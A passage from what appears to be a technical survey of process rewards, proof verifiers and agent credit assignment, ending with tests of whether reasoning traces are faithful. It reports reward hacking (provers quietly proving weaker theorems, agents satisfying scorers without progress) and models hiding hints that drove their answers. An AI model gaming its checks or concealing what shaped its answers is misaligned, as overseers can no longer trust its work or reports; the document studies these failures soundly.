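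DeepSeekMath-V2 uses process supervision in that its verifier grades the reasoning, but each response gets a single reward rather than one for each step of the proof. DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO. Suppose four attempts at a hard problem all contain fatal errors, and the model acknowledges this in only one. That attempt gets a reward of 0.24 and the other three get 0. Its advantage is then +1.73, which applies to the tokens of the faulty proof as well as to those acknowledging the errors.

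"Honest" here means that the generator agrees with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a score of 1, a generator that points out the flaw and scores itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that calls the proof perfect earns 1. The reward therefore encourages honesty only about flaws that the verifier can find.

DeepSeek published no comparison without the self-assessment reward, so its contribution is also unclear. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely copied DeepSeek's reward to train NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but changed the weights to 1 for the proof and 0 for the assessment. Their system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Self-assessment may still have helped, because one of the system's three models had learned to write self-assessments by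 imitation.

### Labels without experts

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples with correct scores. Having experts mark every proof would be slow, so DeepSeek automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof $n$ times.
2. The second checker assesses every analysis that reports a flaw $m$ times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of these assessments confirm it.
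3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that the second checker confirms, the proof gets a 1.
5. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Suppose two of eight analyses of attempt B identify the confusion of area with perimeter and six report no errors. A majority vote would pass the proof, but with $k = 2$ the procedure labels it 0, provided the second checker confirms both analyses. This relies on the idea that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it.

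The procedure completely replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures.

Repeated analysis works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis independently has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, all eight miss it only 6% of the time. But if the verifier can't recognise a certain kind of error, more analyses don't help. The faulty proof gets a 1, and this label trains the next verifier to accept the error.

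### Who graded the results

Some of DeepSeek's results rest on its own models' grades and others on those of mathematicians.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses of held-out proofs | Quality up from 0.85 to 0.96 | Second checker |
| 91 in-house problems, no revision | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas | Verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO | Scores rise with repeated revision | Verifier |
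| IMO 2025 | Five of six problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Four of six solved, partial credit on one | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points | Experts |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is weak evidence because DeepSeek's generator was trained to satisfy this kind of verifier and the other two models were not. The expert grades are much stronger evidence, although DeepSeek arranged the grading itself. The best human score on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, was 90.

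The competition results also depended on a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its analyses, one at a time, and wrote a revised proof for each pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 analyses. DeepSeek published no expert grades for single attempts at these problems, so the results don't separate the effect of training from that of the search.

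The results show that the verifier's judgement was useful. Proofs for the problems that experts considered fully solved passed all 64 analyses, and on the other problems the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

Models often grade proofs more generously than people do. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from NVIDIA, regraded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on the harder half of the IMO-ProofBench benchmark. Another DeepSeek model gave them an average grade of 73.8%, while human graders had given 61.9%. Under a different scoring rule, the grade from that same model fell to 57.7%.

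### Blind spots that generator and verifier share

A policy can learn to exploit a trained scorer, as the Berkeley tests showed for PRMs. DeepSeek counters this by repeatedly retraining the verifier on the generator's newest proofs. But each new generator starts from the current verifier, each later verifier starts from a model that combines both roles, and in the competition search a single model both wrote and graded the proofs. A model that accepts an error when writing a proof may well accept it when grading one. Searching until a proof passes every analysis therefore removes only the errors that the model can detect.

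NVIDIA's system provides direct evidence of this at IMO 2026, where official graders marked its proofs. The system's own verifiers and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both predicted about 32 points, two more than the system received. Both estimates were too high because of Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that model graders in general probably miss such flaws, since models from other companies made the same error.

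They also tested different acceptance rules on 300 proofs, using the jury's verdict as the standard. "RL" is the model they trained by reinforcement learning on proofs, and "imitation" is the one they trained on written proofs and gradings.

| Verifier and rule | Wrong proofs accepted (%) | Right proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 of 8 judgements | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| RL, 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 |
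| Imitation, 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| RL and imitation, 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| RL and imitation, 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |

The proofs were mostly difficult cases, so these rates would be different on ordinary ones. Requiring both trained models to accept a proof worked well because they made different mistakes. The RL model rejected six of the eight wrong proofs that the imitation model had accepted. The combined check also rejected four-fifths of the right proofs, but NVIDIA could tolerate this because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search.

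Even so, one of the 25 accepted proofs relied on a false symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. All three models had given it full marks eight times out of eight.

Provers can also exploit a verifier by changing the problem. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating models, reports that provers sometimes strengthened an assumption or proved only a special case while presenting the result as the original theorem. Such a proof may be correct, so a verifier that looks only for faulty steps would accept it. The paper also reports that a single verifier told to check everything at once tended to miss critical problems.

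### How general models compare with expert graders

Training a verifier is expensive, so some teams use an existing model instead. *QED-Nano* (2026), which presents a small proof-writing model, compares several graders and chooses GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, because it did about as well as the others and was much cheaper. The comparison considers both the graders' scores and the advantages those scores produce. Comparing advantages makes sense for GRPO, because a grader that gives every proof the same extra credit leaves the advantages unchanged. The inflated scores would still be misleading in reported results.

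Agreement between models and experts is still limited. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models. Their main test set was 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. People made these by planting errors in correct solutions. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in marks more than small ones. Two experts marking from 0 to 7 reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and without them the best model reached 0.53.

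DeepSeek's verifier has to grade proofs without a reference solution, which is the harder condition. The comparison isn't direct, because the models tested were mostly general ones and the test used eight possible marks instead of three. The exact figures are also uncertain because the test included only six different problems.

Ospanov and colleagues improved some graders by having the model argue for each of the eight possible marks, then judge repeatedly which argument was fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement, at 0.66, only matched its best earlier score. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't help with unproved theorems.

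### Proofs that a program checks

The proof language Lean checks proofs without relying on the model's judgement. A small program called the *kernel* accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, so a plausible but invalid symmetry argument would not pass. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics.

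In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, the day after the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it could pass.

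The danger is greater when the formal statement is true but weaker than the advertised one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. This resembles the altered problems in *QED*, except that a reader can detect it by comparing two statements, without checking the proof. That comparison can still be difficult. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, for instance, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Lean's main mathematical library.

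Lean's kernel is software, so it can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief surge of bug discoveries in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, which now number 36, and by building checkers that are formally proved never to accept a false theorem. These measures guard against a faulty checker much better than DeepSeek's method, in which the verifier and the second checker eventually became the same model.

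The enormous human effort that formal proof used to require was a good reason to train verifiers for prose, but that reason is now weaker. Anthropic reports in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that its model Claude, working largely on its own, produced a complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers in Lean. But the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, compared with 129 pages for the original. People still need explanations in prose, and a formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying prose is right.

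### Training a prose verifier with Lean

LeanPRM combines the two approaches and, unlike DeepSeekMath-V2, labels individual steps. A model writes a proof in numbered steps, each with a sentence and the matching piece of Lean code. It gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes remain in the proof. Lean then checks the code. The steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect. A second model is meant to filter out failures that come only from the way the code was written. The final verifier reads only the sentences.

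This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human marking. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on them and, for comparison, on the human labels in PRM800K, using the same number of updates. The scores are percentages on tests that neither team of labellers had produced:

| Test | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify (difficult proofs) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
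| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench (first error) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench (short solutions) | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Lean labels worked better for proofs, while human labels worked better for short solutions like those in PRM800K. Some of the Lean labels' advantage may come from training on proofs rather than from the labels themselves, since no run used the same proofs with labels from another source. General models are still better at grading olympiad proofs, with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 85.4 on IMO-GradingBench.

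The labels are also less exact than Lean. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample of steps from the two largest classes of supposed mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 in each class to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these were correct sentences whose Lean code had failed for technical reasons. Lean checks the code, but a model still has to match the code to the sentence. The researchers suggest using their verifiers to give provers step-level rewards, but have not yet trained a prover this way.

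## Step-level rewards for agents that act over many turns: DM-PRM

An *agent* is a model that acts in an environment over many turns. At each turn it writes reasoning, chooses an action and reads the result. For agents, a "step" usually means one whole turn rather than one line of written reasoning.

Researchers often test training methods for agents in two simulated environments, ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld describes household tasks in text, such as putting a hot cup in a cabinet. WebShop imitates a shopping site where the agent must buy a product that matches an instruction. In both, a program checks for success only at the end of the task.

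### Long episodes and few successes

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that an attempt in ALFWorld can last 50 steps and run to more than 20,000 tokens. An action may matter only many steps later, and its effect also depends on what the agent does next.

Small models also rarely succeed before training. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight attempts per task. In the first round, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks. As in mathematics, GRPO learns nothing about the task from such a group. (The agent could still learn to avoid invalid actions, which carried a small penalty.)

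Labelling steps by completion, as Math-Shepherd does, takes a lot of compute for agents because the system has to restore the environment and run the task to the end each time.

### GiGPO: comparing actions taken in the same situation

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, gets step-level credit without extra attempts. Different attempts at a task often pass through identical states, such as the same page of search results. GiGPO groups the actions taken from each such state and compares what followed. An action's return is $\gamma^d$ if the attempt succeeded $d$ steps later and 0 if it failed, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 so that faster success counts for more. GiGPO normalises the returns within the group to get a step advantage $A^S$, then adds it to the ordinary advantage for the whole attempt, $A^E$:

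$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two shopping attempts. In one, the agent opens the second item on a results page, finds that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In the other, it clicks "Next page" and never finds the product. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the three actions on the results page would get these advantages:

| Action | Steps until purchase | Return | Step advantage |
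|---|---|---|---|
| Open first item (right) | 1 | 0.95 | +0.81 |
| Open second item (wrong) | 3 | 0.86 | +0.60 |
| Next page | never | 0 | −1.41 |

The right choice comes out on top, but the wrong click still earns substantial credit because the agent recovered from it.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO achieved success rates of 86.1% on ALFWorld and 67.4% on WebShop, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. GiGPO depends on states recurring exactly. More than 65% of states recurred in ALFWorld, but states may not recur exactly in a noisier environment, and without repeats GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

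The step advantages can also be very noisy. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two successful attempts to buy meat snacks, in which the agent correctly selected the same flavour on the same page. GiGPO gave this click an advantage of 3.33 in the attempt that finished in 8 steps and −1.51 in the one that took 23. In another task, the agent had to cool a pot but washed it instead. This useless action got an advantage of 4.13 in the one attempt that later succeeded. AdaStep reduces the step-level credit when differences in return seem to come from later events rather than the choice of action. It gives the two meat-snack clicks advantages of 1.07 and 0.35.

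### Asking a general model about each step

Fan and colleagues' method, DM-PRM, gets its step scores from a *decision model*, a general-purpose model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text. They used Jev 1.13, a closed model from TypeSafe AI, without training it further. The model receives the task, the first observation, and a log of the agent's actions and their results. For each step, they ask it, "did THIS step make progress toward completing the task?"

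The ALFWorld question also includes criteria for answering it. The answer should be yes if the agent searches a new place that might hold a needed object, picks up such an object, takes it where it belongs, or uses the right appliance on it. The answer should be no if nothing happens, or if the agent repeats itself, returns to a searched place without a reason, or handles an irrelevant object.

If $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of "yes" for step $k$ of attempt $i$, the step's credit is

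$$c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\; 0.1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps of all attempts at the task. Every token in the step then gets the advantage

$$A_{i,k} = A_{i,k}^{\text{RL}} + w\, c_{i,k}$$

where $A^{\text{RL}}$ comes from GRPO, GiGPO or another method, and $w$ is a weight, set to 1 for ALFWorld.

In one household task involving a potato, all eight attempts failed. The decision model still gave high scores to reaching and opening the fridge and the microwave and to taking the potato, and scores near zero to actions that did nothing. The table uses the average scores from the first round of an ALFWorld run, where the mean was 0.15, and assumes a standard deviation of 0.2:

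| Kind of step | Average score | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a new place | 0.48 | +1.65 |
| Take an object | 0.37 | +1.10 |
| Return to a place | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Look around or examine something | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| No effect, or invalid | 0.06 | −0.45 |

In a pilot run on WebShop with this formula, the agent learned to browse instead of buying, and purchases fell from 39 to 23 of 128 attempts within three updates. Untrained agents mostly buy the wrong product, so purchases averaged 0.08 while searches averaged 0.46. Fan and colleagues therefore compared each WebShop step only with steps of the same kind, such as one purchase with other purchases, and reduced $w$ to 0.3.

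### DM-PRM's gains over GRPO and GiGPO

The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over training runs when there was more than one. GraphGPO, a method related to GiGPO, links the visited states into a graph.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
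| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

Adding DM-PRM to GRPO raised success by 23.7 points in familiar rooms, 29.2 in new rooms and 13.1 on WebShop. It also sped up learning on ALFWorld, where GRPO with DM-PRM reached 80% success after 70 updates. GiGPO took 120 updates, and GRPO alone did not reach 80% in 150. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under 20 dollars per run.

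DM-PRM's advantage over GiGPO is smaller. It is clear in new rooms, but the 3.7-point lead in familiar rooms is about as large as the variation between runs. The standard WebShop gain over GRPO was measured mostly on goals that also occur in training. On goals absent from training, DM-PRM raised success from 69.2% to 77.0%, but each method was run only once.

The decision model helped much more than a check for wasted moves. When Fan and colleagues replaced its score with a rule that gave 0 to invalid, repeated or ineffective actions and 1 to all others, the agent learned to look around and examine things, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 updates it solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM, again with one run each.

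But some of the judgement comes from the question itself, which includes an instruction to favour new places over old ones. After training, 37.5% of the agents' steps led to a new place, compared with 14.0% with GRPO. Rewording the question changed little in familiar rooms, but both versions included a description of what counts as progress, so it is unclear how well a question without one would work.

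### What the decision model can judge

The log given to the decision model also ends with a line stating whether the attempt succeeded. In ALFWorld this seems to have little effect on the scores, since the kind of step explained 39% of their variation and the outcome only 7%. The WebShop question, however, includes an instruction to treat the purchased product as right if the attempt succeeded, so the scores partly spread the known outcome over the steps.

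The policy trained with DM-PRM did not collapse like those in the Berkeley tests, where a PRM's score was the only reward. DM-PRM keeps the outcome reward, and an agent that does nothing scores badly. But the DM-PRM runs were short and used a small policy, so they provide little evidence about whether a stronger policy could find actions that only look like progress.

The log contains the agent's actions but not the reasoning behind them. If an agent opens the fridge for a bad reason and finds the potato, the reasoning gets the same credit as the action. DM-PRM can therefore make an agent's actions more useful without making its explanations any sounder. That would be a serious problem for an agent whose users rely on its explanations, such as a medical search agent.

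### ProVer: testing a judge's guess

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a language model to find an important step but not to score it. Their method, ProVer, works in three stages:

1. A judge compares a successful attempt with failed ones and picks a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference.
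2. The system restores the environment as it was just before the segment and just after it, and the policy plays on eight times from each point.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the increase becomes extra credit for the tokens in it.

If the policy succeeds in two of eight continuations started before the segment and six of eight started after it, the bonus is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Setlur and colleagues proposed this progress measure, and DM-PRM applies it only to segments where a judge predicts progress.

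The scores below are average percentages over ALFWorld, WebShop and a task of answering questions by searching documents. CriticSearch uses the same judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, to label actions directly.

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| CriticSearch | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

ProVer beats GRPO by 5.4 and 4.3 points, which the paper's headline figures give as relative gains of 9.91% and 7.12%. Extra attempts alone did not help, so the benefit comes from where ProVer makes them. The judge matters too, since picking segments at random gave worse results in all three environments with the 4-billion-parameter model.

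Testing the judge's guess protects against confident mistakes, but eight continuations make a rough test. If the policy succeeds half the time, a segment that makes no difference will still appear to help in about 40% of cases. ProVer ignores negative results, so these errors don't cancel out. It also needs at least one success in the group, so it can't help when every attempt fails, which is where DM-PRM can add the most.

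CriticSearch and DM-PRM both use direct judgements as rewards, but DM-PRM gained far more, so CriticSearch's modest results may not mean that such judgements make poor rewards. The experiments differ in their policies, judges and scoring rules, and neither paper tests the other's method.

### SCAD: crediting the choice of subtasks

An agent can carry out each action well and still pursue the wrong subtask. *SCAD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing subtasks from carrying them out by having one model alternate between planner and executor. The planner either assigns a subtask or finishes. The executor completes the subtask using search and other tools, then returns a report. Planning steps are therefore explicitly marked, whereas HICRA identifies planning in mathematics from stock phrases.

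After a group of attempts, SCAD merges subtasks and reports with similar meanings into a tree. Where several attempts share the same history, it compares the success rates of their next choices. Suppose eight attempts start from the same question. Four look up a person's birthplace first, and three of those succeed. The other four look up the person's employer first, and one succeeds. SCAD's formula turns these success rates of 0.75 and 0.25 into planning credits of +0.94 and −0.94, before any cap.

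Planning and execution tokens then get different advantages:

$$A_{\text{plan}} = A^{\text{GRPO}} + A^{\text{tree}}, \qquad A_{\text{exec}} = \max(A^{\text{GRPO}}, 0) + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is feedback from a teacher model that scores each execution token. A failed attempt counts against the plan but not directly against its execution, because a bad plan can fail even if the agent carries it out perfectly.

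With a 4-billion-parameter model, SCAD averaged about 46.1% accuracy on eleven text benchmarks, 4.48 points above the strongest other training method and about the same as its teacher's 45.6%. SCAD does not check whether the reports are true, so a plan that leads to a false report still earns credit if the final answer is right.

### Where the training signal lies

The environment reacts only to actions, which make up a small part of the text an agent writes. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, *Resolving Action Bottleneck* found that actions accounted for about 4% of the tokens a 3-billion-parameter model wrote, and reasoning for the rest. The study also measured how uncertain a frozen copy of the model was about each token. The correlation between this uncertainty and how much the rewards varied between attempts was 0.54 for action tokens and about zero for reasoning tokens.

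*Resolving Action Bottleneck* therefore gives reasoning tokens less weight in training. With PPO, this raised the share of correct WebShop purchases from 22.7% to 36.7%. But giving reasoning tokens no weight eventually made training on WebShop collapse, so the reasoning does matter there, even though its average uncertainty does not predict how much results vary. The correlation also comes from a single puzzle and model, and averaging over hundreds of reasoning tokens could hide a few important ones.

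### When a higher process reward means worse work

In DM-PRM, ProVer and SCAD, the outcome still counts towards the reward, and there is evidence that it should. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on building prediction models from tables of data. The process reward gave 55% of its weight to measured performance, 30% to checks on the code and working process, and 15% to the plan. A separate hidden test scored the final work on a scale where 0 is a trivial solution and 1 is a strong reference solution.

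Telling the agents to maximise the process reward barely raised it but made the final work worse:

| Instruction | Change in process reward | Change in final quality |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the reward, criteria hidden | +0.003 | −0.050 |
| Maximise the reward, criteria named | +0.014 | −0.039 |

Without these instructions, the average quality was 0.754, so the instructions lowered it by about 5% to 7%. These agents were only following a prompt, and training a policy on the same reward could lower quality more.

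### Small models and simulated tasks

The training results for DM-PRM, GiGPO, ProVer and SCAD come from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which mixes attempt-level and step-level credit in another way, also uses ALFWorld and WebShop, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These environments are convenient because they need few resources to run, are easy to reset and have clear criteria for success. An agent working on a live website or a company's software can't always return to an earlier state, which ProVer requires, and the value of a step may not be clear from a short log.

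DM-PRM would also help stronger models less on these benchmarks, because fewer of their groups would fail completely. In ProVer's experiments, GRPO alone brought Qwen3.5-4B to 93.8% on ALFWorld. Harder tasks would produce more groups in which every attempt fails, but a general model might also be worse at recognising progress on them.

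## Whether written steps reflect how the answer was reached: FaithMed and tests of faithfulness

DM-PRM scores only an agent's actions. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a medical search agent with rewards for the reasoning behind its actions. At each turn, the agent writes some reasoning, then either searches a library of medical texts or answers the question.

### Five stages of medical reasoning

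Evidence-based medicine teaches doctors to ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the result. Zhang and colleagues worked with clinicians to turn these five stages into 15 yes-or-no criteria, three for each stage.

| Stage | Steps it applies to | One of its criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The first step | Picks out the patient's features that decide the answer |
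| Acquire | Every search | Names a specific gap in knowledge and searches for exactly that |
| Appraise | Any step that follows a search with results | Cited passages support the claims attributed to them |
| Apply | The same steps as appraise | Checks whether a passage fits this patient |
| Assess | The answer | Names an early guess, the clue against it and the better answer |

A step can fall under several stages. If the agent searches once and then answers, the search counts under ask and acquire, and the answer counts under appraise, apply and assess. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marks each criterion as met or unmet.

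The team started with 26 criteria and tried them on 300 traces from a stronger model. An automatic procedure merged criteria that measured nearly the same thing, dropped those that traces almost always or almost never met, and rewrote those that seldom applied. A medical expert edited the final list.

### Comparing steps that rest on similar evidence

FaithMed scores a first search and a final answer by different criteria, so their raw scores are not comparable. It borrows GiGPO's idea of comparing steps taken in the same situation. All first steps for a question form one group, and later steps are grouped together if the agent has just retrieved nearly the same text.

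Let $J_m$ be 1 if a step meets criterion $m$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\mu_m$ be the group's average on that criterion. The step's process reward $r^P$ is the mean of $J_m - \mu_m$ over the criteria that apply. FaithMed normalises this reward within the group and adds it to the usual outcome advantage $A^O$:

$$A = A^O + 0.05 \cdot \frac{r^P - \mathrm{mean}(r^P)}{\mathrm{std}(r^P)}$$

One case in the paper is a 12-year-old with four skin patches from leprosy. The retrieved guidance reserves a three-drug treatment for patients with six or more patches. Suppose the model finds this passage in all four of its attempts, checks it against the number of patches in three of them, and scores equally well on the other criteria in all four. The normalised process scores are then +0.58 for each of those three attempts and −1.73 for the fourth.

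Multiplying by 0.05 reduces the careless step's penalty to 0.09, which is small compared with typical outcome advantages of around 1. But the process term still provides a signal when the outcome advantage is zero because every attempt at a question succeeds or every attempt fails.

### Gains in accuracy and rubric scores

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The scores are average accuracy over seven medical benchmarks.

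| Training | 1.7B (%) | 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, no further training | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Outcome reward | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Outcome reward and one process score per attempt | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Outcome reward and step scores (FaithMed) | 47.8 | 61.2 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 46.0 | 57.4 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward and step scores | 47.1 | 59.5 |

FaithMed beats outcome training by 6.8 and 4.7 points. The paper's introduction gives an average gain of 10.8%, which does not match its tables. Giving the whole attempt a single process score hardly helped, probably because an early search then gets credit or blame for how the agent later judges the evidence.

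The advantage shrinks to 1.1 and 2.1 points if the model first imitates traces from DeepSeek-R1. Over half of the 4B model's gain over outcome training comes from one medical calculation benchmark, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5% on a health benchmark that the team kept out of training.

The reasoning also met more of the criteria:

| Stage | 4B before training (%) | 4B after FaithMed (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
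|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 87.0 | 90.4 | 94.7 |
| Acquire | 30.2 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| Appraise | 26.1 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Apply | 23.3 | 41.4 | 46.2 |
| Assess | 9.0 | 19.1 | 14.6 |

Training rewarded these same criteria, so some improvement was to be expected. The comparison also leaves out the model trained on outcomes alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement depends on the step scores. Removing the criteria for one stage from training usually lowered that stage's score by 8 to 9 points, so the agent learns the specific habits the criteria describe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria and still make unsupported claims.

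### Support from evidence is a different property

In FaithMed, "faithful" means that the reasoning agrees with the retrieved evidence. A reader can check this by comparing each claim with the passage it cites, but this comparison does not show whether the claim influenced the answer.

Suppose an agent working on the fence problem finds a page that explains perimeters, cites it accurately and writes out attempt A, but it actually chose 36 because someone's brother suggested it. Its written reasoning is faithful to the evidence but not to the computation that produced the answer. The reverse happens if the agent misreads the page, multiplies the sides as a result, and accurately reports those steps.

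Some of FaithMed's criteria come close to measuring the second property, but they rely on the text alone. An agent fails one criterion for searches if it searches only for show after mostly settling on an answer, but it would pass if it never wrote that it had settled. The criterion for a change of mind could even reward fabrication, because an agent that gets the right answer immediately can meet it only by describing a wrong guess it never made.

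*FaithRL* (2026) uses "faithful" in yet another sense, close to what this report calls "correct", because a language model compares each sentence with a reference solution. Training with rewards for faithful steps raised their share in GSM8K solutions with correct answers from 52.3% to 68.3%.

### The hint test

To find out whether a trace reflects what produced the answer, an experimenter can plant a known influence. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using multiple-choice questions from two collections, MMLU and GPQA. They tested six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on other models and describes the steps:

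1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. If the answer changes to that option, the hint counts as having influenced the model.
4. A judge reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced and acknowledged}}{\text{influenced}}$$

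In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so they were not simply too short to mention the hint.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning only modestly raised the rate at which models mentioned hints, and then the rate levelled off. Such training can make a model rely more on written steps when these help it find the answer, but it gives no extra reward for mentioning a hint. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during training mentioned them in their traces less than 2% of the time.

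The test covers only influences that the experimenter thought to plant. A model may also switch to the hinted option for some other reason. If its trace then leaves out the hint, the test counts the trace as unfaithful even though the hint had no effect.

### Repeats on newer models

Young tested 12 open models, most of them newer, on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and 69.7% of the traces for those answers included an acknowledgment of the hint. A second method, which searched for phrases that signal acknowledgment and then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, put the share at 82.6%.

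| Model | Main judge (%) | Second method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 |

These higher rates are weak evidence of progress since the Anthropic study, because the same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 39% in that study and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the hosted version of the model may have changed. Comparisons within Young's study are safer. The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models scored 15 and 12 points higher than the older ones, though they differ in much besides their training date.

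How often traces acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They did so in 79.4% of cases when the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. When the hint quoted a professor's opinion, the main judge counted 53.9% of traces as acknowledging it, while the second method, a phrase search, counted 97.3%. The main judge assessed whether the trace relied on the opinion, whereas the phrase search counted any mention of it. A model can easily mention the professor, present its answer as independently worked out and still choose the professor's option.

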